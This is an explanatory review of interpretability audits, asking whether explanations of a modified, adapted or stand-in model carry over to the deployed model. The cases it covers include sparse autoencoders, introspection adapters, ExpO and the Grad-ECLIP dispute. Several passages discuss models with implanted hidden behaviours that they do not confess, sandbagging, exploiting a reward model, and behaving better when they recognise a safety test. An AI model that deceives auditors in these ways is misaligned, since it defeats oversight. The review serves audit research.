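# Changing a model to fit its explanation, and whether the audit still applies to the deployed system

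## Which model an explanation describes

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Safety auditors use it to look for things that ordinary testing can miss, such as a hidden goal. Large models are hard to explain directly, so some methods first retrain or simplify the model, or build a simpler imitation of it, and then explain the result. That explanation describes the new model. Whether it also describes the deployed system depends on what changed and what the auditor wants to conclude.

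Suppose a company finetunes its model to make its inner workings easier to read, for instance by fitting it to a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. An auditor studies the readable version and finds no sign of deception. But the finetuning made the model somewhat less accurate, so the company ships the version from before the finetuning. The auditor has learned something about the readable version. The shipped version may be just as honest, but it may also have a deceptive tendency that the finetuning happened to remove, or one that survived the finetuning in a form the auditor could no longer recognise. The auditor can't tell which of these is true from the audit alone.

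### How far apart two models are

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a new list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. At the end, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Only the activations change from one prompt to the next, since the weights are fixed.

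Finetuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. It either changes the existing weights or, as with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), freezes them and trains a small number of added weights. The original model is the one that existed before anyone tried to make it easier to explain, and the modified model is the result.

Two measures of the difference between them come up constantly. Cross-entropy loss is the average penalty for the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next. For a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, in units called nats, and lower is better. KL divergence compares two whole distributions, $P$ from the original model and $Q$ from the modified one:

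$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

It is zero only if the two are equal.

Suppose that after the question "Did you delete the file?", the original model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "No" 0.4 and "Perhaps" 0.1, while the modified model gives "Yes" 0.5, "No" 0.1 and "Perhaps" 0.4. If the text continues with "Yes", both models incur the same loss, −ln 0.5, or about 0.69 nats, so an auditor who compared only the loss on this token would see no change. The KL divergence is 0.4 ln 4 + 0.1 ln ¼, or about 0.42 nats, because the modified model has shifted most of the probability of a denial to an evasive answer. KL divergence detects this change, but like loss, it measures only differences in outputs, and only on the prompts tested.

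### Four ways to pair an audit with a deployment

The most direct arrangement is to explain the original model and deploy that same model. For example, the evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 come from the models' final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. An audit's conclusions apply to the deployed model only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computed, and nothing relevant changes between audit and release. The second condition is easy to break because the deployed model is the exact system that users reach, including its numerical precision, added modules and instructions. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for instance, have identical weights but different safeguards. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), outside evaluators tested the model's refusals on an early snapshot. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6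 System Card*, the company explains that it runs its evaluations without system-level safeguards to check the underlying model. This is sensible, but it means the tested system is not quite the one users get.

A developer can instead modify the model and deploy the modified version. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes this approach and sets two conditions for an explanation that scores how much each part of the input mattered. The scores must predict the effects of interventions on the model within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have included interventions of the same kind. If the explanation works by masking words, for example, the training must have included masked text. If the explanation is faithful, how much the modified model differs from the original no longer matters to the audit. The developer does, however, need to repeat every safety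 test run before the modification.

In the case of the readable model above, the company modified the model, audited the modified version and deployed the original. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a real method of this kind in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained several hundred copies of a model, each with a known implanted behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained a single low-rank adapter across all the copies, minimising the cross-entropy loss on a correct description of each copy's behaviour. An auditor attaches the finished adapter to a new finetuned model, asks the model what is unusual about itself, and can detach the adapter before release. The audit's conclusions apply to the original only if the modified model still does or reports whatever the original does, and the modification adds no behaviours of its own.

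Finally, an auditor can study a stand-in model and leave the original unchanged. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes two well-known explainers, LIME and SHAP, as fitting a simple model to predict the complex model's behaviour in a small region around a chosen input. The stand-in has to agree with the original on every input the conclusion covers, but these explainers fit it only to that small region. If the conclusion is about how the original reaches its answers, agreement on the answers is not enough.

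### Training a model to suit its explainer

The practice of changing a model to fit its explanation is older than today's chatbots. A simple case is ExpO, short for Explanation-based Optimization, which Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, introduced in 2020. They started from a weakness of LIME. To explain a predicted house price, LIME samples imaginary houses close to the real one, records the model's predictions for them and fits a linear formula, in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If the model's predictions bend sharply in that neighbourhood, no linear formula fits them and the explanation is wrong. ExpO trains the model so that one does fit:

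$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(L(f,x_i,y_i)+\gamma\,R(f,\mathcal N_{x_i})\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and correct answer of example $i$. The term $L$ is the ordinary prediction error. The regulariser $R$ penalises the model for being hard to explain in the neighbourhood $\mathcal N_{x_i}$ around the input, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of that penalty. When $\gamma$ is zero, this is ordinary training.

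To compute $R$, the procedure draws $m$ points $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ from the neighbourhood, runs the model on them, finds the linear coefficients $\beta$ that fit the predictions best, and averages the squared errors that remain:

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x'_j)-\beta^{\top}x'_j\big)^2$$

Every step is differentiable, so training can change the model to reduce the mismatch between it and its explanation. LIME adjusts only the explanation to improve the fit, while ExpO also adjusts the model.

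Regularisation did little harm to accuracy, at least on small problems. Across seven regression datasets, Plumb and colleagues improved their explanation metrics by at least about 25%, and often by more than 50%. Prediction error fell on three of the datasets and stayed about the same on the others. They also asked people to raise a predicted house price by changing one feature at a time, using the explanations as a guide. The 54 participants whose data they kept needed an average of 8.00 steps with the regularised model and 11.45 with the normally trained one.

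An example from Plumb and colleagues shows why it matters which model an explanation describes. For the same house, LIME gave the local crime rate a coefficient of −0.1 and the distance to employment centres −0.4 when explaining an ordinary model, but 0.0 and −0.2 when explaining a regularised one. The mismatch between LIME's formula and the model fell from 1.15 to 0.02, yet the two kinds of model predict about equally well on this dataset, with mean squared errors of 0.14 and 0.15. Some of the difference in coefficients probably comes from LIME's poor fit to the ordinary model, so it does not prove that the two networks weigh crime differently. But the regularised model's explanation cannot be expected to hold for the ordinary model. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem by explaining and testing the regularised model itself.

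Tree regularisation applies the same idea to decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) build on a method from 2018. They fit a tree to the network's predictions and penalise the network for the average number of questions needed to reach an answer. Fitting a tree is not differentiable, so they train a second small network to estimate that number from the main network's weights. On a synthetic task, a strong penalty shrank the tree to three questions, which matched the rule that had generated the data. However, a model shaped for one explainer may not suit another. Plumb and colleagues point out that LIME explains small decision trees badly.

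### The Grad-ECLIP dispute

An explanation is misleading if it describes a modified model but is presented as explaining the original. In *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, Cui and Fan (2026) make this criticism of Grad-ECLIP, a method for explaining CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches an image. Grad-ECLIP produces a heat map of the image regions or caption words behind a given score.

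The modification is to attention, the operation by which a model weighs information from different parts of its input. CLIP's attention layers have several heads, each of which does this separately on a share of the channels. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *Grad-ECLIP*, the extended paper on their method, that they replace these heads with a single one to produce their maps, because the multi-head version also highlights some of the context around the object, while a single head gives a map focused on the object itself. For images they explain the last layer, and for text the last eight. They keep the original weights and don't retrain the model to work with its new structure.

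Cui and Fan measured how this affects CLIP. On 10,000 pictures from ImageNet-V2, a standard test of image classification, the original model put the right label first 55.90% of the time. With one head in the last image layer, accuracy fell to 2.22%. Changing only the last text layer lowered it to 51.93%, and changing the last eight text layers lowered it to 31.29%. In a small example with two images and two captions, the modified model gave its highest score to a mismatched pair. Cui and Fan conclude that explanations should be faithful to the original model, and that anyone who must change its structure has to make sure the two models remain sufficiently similar. They also argue that if the modified model's explanation is also the original's, then two models with very different abilities share one explanation.

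They acknowledge that they have a stake in the matter, because reviewers kept asking them to compare their own methods with Grad-ECLIP. Their results still settle the narrow point, since a network that labels only 2% of pictures correctly is too different from CLIP to show how CLIP works.

The heat maps still have some use, however. Zhao and colleagues tested them by deleting pixels in order of supposed importance and measuring how far CLIP's accuracy fell, and Grad-ECLIP did better than every other method they tried. When Cui and Fan ran a similar test, accuracy was 71% before any deletion, so they must have been testing the intact CLIP. It fell to about 52% after they removed the top tenth of the pixels. A map computed on a broken model therefore helped locate pixels that the working model needs. Cui and Fan explain this by saying that Grad-ECLIP gives little weight to where the model's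 attention went and relies on gradients, which indicate where attention should go for a better match. Such a map can show where the dog is in a picture without showing how CLIP found it.

### Three kinds of safety conclusion

Conclusions about a model's behaviour on tested prompts, about its internal mechanism, and about the absence of something in it each need different evidence before they can be applied to another model. The dispute depends on this difference, which matters even more in safety work.

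Findings about behaviour on tested prompts are the easiest to transfer to the deployed model, because anyone with access can run the same prompts on it. If nobody does, small differences are hard to interpret. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), put the noise in most evaluations at a few percentage points, depending on the exact checkpoint, the scaffold (the software around the model) and the run. Noise of that size would hide a harmful answer that appears once in ten thousand prompts. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that if a developer tests many snapshots and uses the results to steer training until most tests pass, the released model passes by construction. Passing is then weaker evidence about how the model behaves on prompts outside the test.

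A conclusion about mechanism explains why a model behaves as it does, for example that it refuses a request because it recognises the request as dangerous and not because of a keyword. Such a conclusion may not hold for a second model with matching outputs, since two models can give the same refusal for different reasons. An audit can also identify a behaviour correctly but miss the reason for it. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that grades a model's answers during training. The model reported 16 of its 52 implanted behaviours with the adapter attached, compared with 2 without it. Its answers never included the behaviours' shared aim, which was to score well with the reward model.

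Absence is the hardest of the three. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and no long-horizon strategic deception. Although this monitoring was done on the model itself rather than a modified copy, the result is only as reliable as the monitoring's ability to detect such behavior. Auditing a modified model adds a second source of error, because the change may have removed or disguised what the auditor is looking for.

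The adapter results show that a detection rate is little help in judging whether a behaviour is absent. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours that they had learned not to confess, an AI investigator equipped with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool. But every model had an implanted behaviour and the investigator always made ten guesses, so the test does not measure how often a clean model gets a clean report. Shenoy and colleagues say that the rate of false alarms is high. On models that were not sandbagging, 15.8% of responses claimed some form of it, compared with 33.0% on two models that were. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that on their own set of seven implanted behaviours the adapters missed some entirely and consistently reported wrong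 ones instead.

The company with the readable model could usefully plant a known deception in the original, repeat the finetuning and see whether the auditor still finds it. The result can depend on when the company plants the deception. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours from AuditBench. The adapted model reported a behaviour in 22% to 26% of responses when the behaviour entered the model after they had trained the adapter, but in only 8% to 10% when it had been in the base model all along.

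## Finetuning a model around a fixed dictionary of features

The company with the readable model had finetuned it to fit a sparse autoencoder. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) introduced a method of this kind, which trains the model around a finished dictionary of features so that it loses less performance when it has to work from those features alone. The method recovers part of the lost performance, but training the dictionary instead recovers about as much, so changing the model for an audit is hard to justify.

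### How a dictionary rewrites an activation

The usual view is that a model stores more concepts than an activation has entries by spreading each concept over many entries, so a single entry means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these concepts. Each feature in its dictionary is a direction, which is a list with as many numbers as the activation has entries.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a version called TopK. For an activation $x$ it computes

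$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from its input $x$ and multiplies the result by the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which gives every feature in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction, sums the results and adds the offset back to produce the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

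The reconstruction $\hat x$ is rarely exact, because a few features have to account for everything in the activation. The missing part, $x-\hat x$, is the error term. Suppose that an activation is made up of three features at right angles to one another, with scores of 5, 2 and 0.6, and that $k$ is 2. The dictionary drops the weakest feature, so the squared error is 0.36 out of a total of 29.36, or about 1.2%. This error is small, but if the dropped feature recorded that the sentence contains the word "not", the later layers will continue the sentence as if it meant the opposite.

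Researchers measure how much a dictionary misses by replacing $x$ with $\hat x$ at the dictionary's layer and running the remaining layers on the result. Those layers no longer receive what the dictionary dropped, so their predictions get worse and the cross-entropy loss rises. The size of the increase depends on how heavily the later layers rely on the missing part, which the squared error doesn't measure. Adding the error term back restores the original output exactly but leaves part of the computation unexplained. According to a review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), removing the error terms severely disrupts the model.

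In an early test on a large model, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. When they replaced the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of the compute. An older scoring method gave the same dictionary 98.2%, because it defined zero as the performance of a model whose activations at that layer had all been set to zero. That model is so bad that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* added that many of the features were still hard to interpret and that the company had no good way to check its interpretations.

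### Training the model to work with its dictionary

Chen and colleagues freeze a trained dictionary and attach low-rank adapters to the model. An adapter replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W+BA$, and training changes only the narrow matrices $A$ and $B$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% as many.

For each training text $t$, the procedure runs the original model and records its next-token probabilities. It runs the text again with the dictionary inserted and the adapters attached, and adjusts the adapters to bring the two sets of probabilities together:

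$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{orig}}(\cdot\mid t)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{dict},\,W+BA}(\cdot\mid t)\big)\Big]$$

The adapters are trained to match the original model's whole output distribution, so training does not directly reward them for predicting text better than the original did. The objective also covers the adapted model only with the dictionary inserted, so it does not keep the adapted model close to the original after the dictionary is removed.

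The type of dictionary limits where the adapters can go. In a JumpReLU dictionary, a feature is active whenever its score exceeds a learned threshold, so the number of active features varies from token to token. Training the layers before such a dictionary could push more scores over their thresholds. This would let more information through and lower the KL divergence, but the explanation would need more features per token. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, describes this as a way for the adapters to "cheat". A penalty on the number of active features would not easily fix this, because that number changes in jumps and provides no gradient for training. Chen and colleagues therefore adapt only the layers after a JumpReLU dictionary. With a TopK dictionary, which always keeps $k$ features, they can adapt every layer.

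If training leaves the layers before a single dictionary unchanged, the dictionary receives the same activation on a given text as it did in the original model, so the same features are active. An auditor's finding that a "fraud" feature is active on a certain email therefore holds for both models, but a finding about how the later layers use that feature may not, because training changed those layers. The guarantee that the same features are active doesn't hold for a TopK dictionary if the earlier layers also have adapters, or for any dictionary after the first if there are several.

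### How much of the loss comes back

On Google's open Gemma 2 models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, adaptation closed only 30 to 55% of the gap in loss between the original model and the same model with a dictionary inserted. Adapting a single layer gave 88% of the improvement, which suggests that much of the adapters' effect is a fairly simple correction.

Adaptation helped most when Chen and colleagues inserted seven dictionaries into Llama-3.1-8B at once. Each dictionary works on an activation that the earlier ones have already distorted, so the errors build up. Without adaptation, the loss was 7.83 nats and the model was close to useless. Adaptation lowered the loss to 2.78 nats and made the model work again, raising the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token from about 0.04% to about 6%.

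These are averages, and adaptation made the loss worse on 37% of tokens. Some worsening was to be expected, because the training objective rewards agreement with the original model's distribution, not a better score on each token. But an auditor who cares about a particular kind of text can't assume that the adapted model is better on it. Chen and colleagues also found that the model's activations were slightly closer to the original's after adaptation. This is some evidence that the adapters repair the original computation rather than replace it, though a slight improvement can't rule out substantial differences.

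### Four models with four scores

The dictionary can be in or out and the adapters on or off, and Chen and colleagues ran all four combinations on standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, Gemma-2-9B scored as follows.

| Model | MMLU score (%) | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0 | |
| Original with dictionary | 64.2 | −5.8 |
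| Adapted | 68.8 | −1.2 |
| Adapted with dictionary | 65.7 | −4.3 |

Inserting the dictionary lowers the original model's score by 5.8 points, and adaptation recovers 1.5 of them, about a quarter. The adapted model scores 3.1 points higher without the dictionary than with it, even though Chen and colleagues trained it only with the dictionary in place. That higher score is still 1.2 points below the original model's. On an exam of about 14,000 questions, this is a net loss of about 170 correct answers, but the two models could differ on many more questions because gains and losses cancel in an average.

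The statement "we audited Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder" could refer to any of these models, or to the original with the dictionary only reading its activations. Suppose an auditor studies the adapted model with its dictionary attached, which scores 65.7. If the developer detaches the dictionary before release, perhaps to save computation, users get the model that scores 68.8. If the developer also detaches the adapters, users get the original.

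The benchmark scores provide little evidence about safety. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the adapted model still refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its refusals), or whether it deceives users, sandbags or pursues a hidden goal. The training objective gives only weak protection against changes in these behaviours because it averages over the training texts. If one text in a million triggers a hidden behaviour, a change in the model's response to that text barely affects the average.

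### Whether being closer is close enough

Chen and colleagues concede that changing the model may be unacceptable for some uses, but argue that the adapted model with its dictionary is closer to the original model than the unadapted model with the same dictionary. This is true for average loss and MMLU score. Whether it helps depends on which version of the model the developer audits and which it deploys.

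If the developer explains the original model and deploys it unchanged, the reply is irrelevant. An auditor can use a dictionary to read the original model's activations without replacing them with the reconstruction, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A gap in behaviour arises only if the auditor insists on running the model through the reconstruction.

A developer who deploys the adapted model with its dictionary in place doesn't need the reply for the audit either, because the audited and deployed models are the same. Commercially, the comparison that matters is with the original model, and the deployed system scores 4.3 points lower on MMLU. If the developer ships the adapted model without the dictionary, the similarity between the original and the adapted model with the dictionary doesn't establish anything about the shipped model.

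The reply matters most when an auditor studies the adapted model and the developer deploys the original. In that case, it shows that adapting the model is better than only inserting a dictionary. But the auditor needs to know how far the adapted model is from the deployed one, and it could be far away while still being closer than a badly damaged model. With seven dictionaries in Llama, the unadapted model had a loss of 7.83 nats, so almost any working language model would have been closer to the original.

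Similar outputs are also weak evidence that the two models work the same way. Suppose the original model behaves better when it recognises a safety test, and the dictionary drops the part of the activation that records this. The adapters don't receive that information, but they can learn to predict it from features that often accompany it, such as formal wording. The adapted model then behaves much like the original on the training texts. An auditor studying the adapted model would conclude that formal wording makes the model cautious and miss that the deployed model responds to being tested.

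An auditor can also treat the adapted model and its dictionary as a stand-in for the original, without claiming that they are the same system. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes an unadapted model with a dictionary inserted as a proxy for the base model. The reply is then a fair argument for choosing one stand-in over another, but the auditor still has to show that the chosen one is good enough.

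Agreement on most tokens wouldn't be enough to show that, because most text is easy to predict. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds sparse, readable adapters to a base model so that it reproduces a reasoning model derived from it. Even without adapters, the base model chose the same most likely token as the reasoning model about 61% of the time. The paper therefore also compares the two models' internal states, swaps adapted layers into the reasoning model to measure how much its outputs change, and checks the length and accuracy of long answers. An auditor who wanted to rely on a model adapted to a dictionary would want tests at least as demanding.

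### Training the dictionary to suit the model

The gap in loss comes from a mismatch between the model and its dictionary, so changing either one can reduce it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, froze the model and trained the dictionary to preserve the model's output. In their simplest version, training minimises the KL divergence between outputs with and without the dictionary, plus a penalty on feature activity that keeps the number of active features low. This loss has no term for how well the dictionary reconstructs the activation.

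In GPT-2 small, the end-to-end dictionary raised the loss by less than 45% as much as an ordinary dictionary with the same number of active features. For a rise of about 0.14 nats at the same layer, the ordinary dictionary needed 69 active features per token and the end-to-end one needed 28. The end-to-end dictionary took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

However, the model could now reach the same outputs by a different internal route, even though none of its weights had changed. With the end-to-end dictionary inserted, activations in later layers were much further from the original's than with an ordinary one. When Braun and colleagues repeated the training from a different random start, they got quite different features, which suggests that many sets of features can produce the same outputs. They corrected this by adding a term for the later layers:

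$$L=D_{KL}+\phi\,\lVert z\rVert_1+\frac{\beta}{N-l}\sum_{j=l+1}^{N-1}\big\lVert \hat a^{(j)}-a^{(j)}\big\rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of layers and $l$ is the dictionary's layer. The values $a^{(j)}$ and $\hat a^{(j)}$ are the activations at layer $j$ without and with the dictionary, and $\phi$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the two added terms. With this addition, the later activations stayed about as close to the original model's as with an ordinary dictionary, the features were similar across random starts, and most of the efficiency gain remained. The same term could be added to the objective for adapting a model, where the risk of the model computing its output by a different internal route is at least as great.

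Karvonen found a way to get most of the benefit with less compute. He trained a dictionary in the ordinary way, then switched to a mixture of squared error and KL divergence for only the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5% to 10% of a typical training run. At each step he rescaled the KL term to match the squared error in size, so neither dominated. This closed 20 to 50% of the gap in loss. On Gemma-2-2B, it took about half the time of full end-to-end training and matched or beat it in most settings, but did worse when the dictionary could use only 20 features per token.

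Karvonen also compared finetuning the dictionary with training adapters on the model, using a TopK dictionary with 80 active features and 25 million training tokens for each method. Finetuning the dictionary did slightly better than adapting all of the model's layers and much better than adapting only the layers after the dictionary. Combining it with other corrections added little. Even a rank-2 adapter on the dictionary captured more than half of the improvement. Karvonen infers that ordinary training leaves a common error that several methods can easily correct, which is consistent with the 88% that Chen and colleagues got from one layer.

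This leaves an auditor little reason to change the model. If a short finetune of the dictionary lowers the loss as much as adapting the model does, the auditor can improve the dictionary and keep the original model. Karvonen similarly notes that many interpretability researchers prefer to analyse an unmodified model. Chen and colleagues' method is still useful when the dictionary has to stay fixed, for example because people have already labelled its features and built monitors on them.

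A lower loss does not guarantee a more useful dictionary. Karvonen's results were mixed on SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful dictionaries are. Finetuning made ReLU dictionaries, an older type, better at isolating single concepts but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. TopK dictionaries changed less, and some of their changes went in the opposite direction. Fully end-to-end dictionaries scored notably lower on several tests despite a similar loss. Karvonen allows that they may be more faithful to the model and just harder to interpret with current tests.

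Braun and colleagues count a feature as important if it helps explain the model's behaviour on the training texts, and they see it as an advantage that their method can remove other features. This is a problem for safety work, because the method could also remove a feature that detects the trigger for a hidden behaviour. Such a feature would have almost no effect on ordinary text, so training a dictionary on output alone does little to preserve it. Training the dictionary to reconstruct activations might preserve it, if the feature is active often or strongly enough. The adapters have the same problem, because they are also trained to match outputs.

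### Training the model and dictionary together

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) replace activations throughout a network with the sum of the $k$ most similar vectors from a learned codebook. Each vector is either fully on or off, so this restricts activations more tightly than a sparse autoencoder does. They finetune the model and codebooks together on the ordinary language-modelling loss, plus a term that keeps the chosen vectors near the activations they replace. In preliminary experiments, freezing the model gave significantly worse results.

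How much performance dropped depended on how tight the restriction was. A model with 410 million parameters had a loss of 2.41 nats on Wikipedia text after ordinary finetuning and between 2.55 and 3.03 with codebooks. The version that Tamkin and colleagues interpreted had a loss of 2.74, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters (2.72). In a smaller experiment, they trained networks on random walks through 100 states, in which only some moves are legal. The version they analysed had a loss of 1.27, against 1.18 without codebooks, but only 64% of the moves it generated were legal, compared with 97% for the ordinary network.

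Lai and Heimersheim went further in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* and trained the model from scratch with dictionaries attached. They added each dictionary's reconstruction error and sparsity penalty to the model's ordinary loss, and divided the reconstruction error by the size of the activation so that training couldn't reduce it just by shrinking the activations. They then discarded the dictionaries and trained new ones on the finished model. At about 50 active features, the new dictionaries raised the loss less than dictionaries for a normally trained model did, though the benefit was unreliable at one layer.

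A reader asked Lai and Heimersheim whether they had discarded the first dictionaries because these had "co-evolved" with the model and would seem more interpretable than they were. They replied that the first dictionaries were quite good, and that they needed new ones to show that the model's own weights had changed. Their evidence comes from a four-layer network that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time and that overfitted its small dataset. They also warn that better scores don't necessarily mean better explanations, because a model could learn to pack several concepts into one feature, although they saw no sign of this.

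Training from scratch leaves no original model to compare with or return to, so the developer has to commit the computing time and accept any lost capability before knowing how the model will turn out.

### Newer dictionaries for unchanged models

Several methods from 2026 freeze the model and train only the dictionary. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train a dictionary at each layer to predict which features will be active at the next one. They begin at the last layer, where the target is the model's output distribution, and work backwards. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as for ordinary sparse autoencoders and less than half as long as for end-to-end ones. Across eight models, the largest being Gemma-2-2B, features in neighbouring layers corresponded more closely than with seven other methods. Because the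 training directly rewards this correspondence, the researchers give more weight to experiments in which they changed or removed features and observed the effect on the output.

*ReSAE* (2026) addresses the errors that build up when several layers have dictionaries. Much of a later activation is carried forward from an earlier one, and separate dictionaries waste capacity learning it again. The method aims to avoid this repetition by using a linear formula to predict the later activation from the earlier one. Errors also arise when text differs from the dictionary's training data. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses these by adapting the explainer while keeping every model frozen.

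Using a fixed dictionary with established labels may not require changing the model. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single dictionary for several language models. To add another model, the method freezes the dictionary and trains a new encoder and decoder that translate between it and the model's activations. *SharedSAE* used this method to add Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which was finetuned to follow instructions, to a dictionary built on base models. Reconstruction was as good as with a dictionary trained for this model alone, with a score ratio of 1.006. An auditor could start with the existing labels, but would still need to check that each one describes the same concept in the instruct model, especially for features related to refusal, which instruction training is likely to have changed.

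## Retraining a finished model to use fewer or simpler parts

A dictionary of features describes what a model's activations contain, but to explain how the model gets from a prompt to an answer, an auditor also has to trace how information moves between its parts. This is hard in an ordinary language model because almost every part can affect almost every later one. Some researchers make it easier by retraining the finished model to use fewer connections, or to do without a component that complicates the analysis. Both kinds of retraining can be done with little increase in average loss, but the mechanism an auditor finds afterwards may be a product of the retraining.

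### Switching off attention edges

Attention moves information between tokens. In each head, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. The head compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Each link from one token to another within a head is an edge. The weights are never exactly zero, so an auditor can't rule out any edge in advance.

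Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, put an on/off gate on every edge. When token $i$ reads from token $j$, the gate and the head's output are

$$A_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(q_i^{\top}k_j)\big),\qquad o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,w_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ the key, $v_j$ the value and $w_{ij}$ the ordinary attention weight. The gate $A_{ij}$ is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed), and the probability that it is open is the sigmoid of the product of the query and key. The gate is open 98% of the time when that product is 4 and 0.25% of the time when it is −6.

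The gates have no weights of their own, so training can close one only by changing the queries or keys, which also determine the attention weights. Draye and colleagues trained all of GPT-2's weights. For OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they used low-rank adapters on both the attention and feed-forward layers. Training could therefore change how any layer worked.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates, on condition that the loss stays below a limit:

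$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}|A_l|\quad\text{subject to}\quad CE\le\tau$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathbb{E}|A_l|$ for the sum of the gate probabilities in layer $l$, $CE$ for the cross-entropy loss and $\tau$ for the limit. The procedure enforces the limit with an adjustable multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\ \min_\theta\Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}|A_l|+\lambda\,(CE-\tau)\Big]$$

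Training alternates between changing $\theta$ to reduce the expression in brackets and changing $\lambda$ to increase it. If the loss is below the limit, $CE-\tau$ is negative, so $\lambda$ falls. The count of open gates then matters more, and the model closes more of them. If the loss is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises until prediction takes priority again. When the loss spiked about 100,000 steps into the OLMo-7B run, the pressure to close gates eased automatically and the model recovered.

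The 124-million-parameter GPT-2 started with a loss of 3.48 nats. With a target of 3.50, it kept only 0.22% of its edges active. On the 64-token texts that Draye and colleagues used, that is an average of fewer than ten edges per head, or less than one per token. OLMo-7B started at 2.25 and, with a target of 2.29, kept 0.44% of its edges active. That rise of 0.04 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 4%. Each model took about two weeks to train, GPT-2 on one GPU and OLMo-7B on eight.

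The researchers chose in advance how much the loss could rise, and the procedure uses that whole allowance to close more gates, so the small rise doesn't show that the models changed little. Models with the same loss can also behave differently. Draye and colleagues give benchmark scores for OLMo-7B and long-context scores for Llama 3.2 1B, but they acknowledge that tasks needing dense or long-range attention require more study. GPT-2 and the version of OLMo-7B they used are base models, trained only to predict text and not to refuse requests, so testing them can't show whether the method weakens a chat model's safeguards.

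### How much smaller the circuits are

A circuit is the subset of a model's parts and connections that carries out one task. To find the circuits, Draye and colleagues replaced an attention head's output with its output on an altered prompt and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. They ranked the heads by this effect, disabled all but the highest-ranked, and counted how many the model needed to recover 90% of that preference. They did the same for individual connections.

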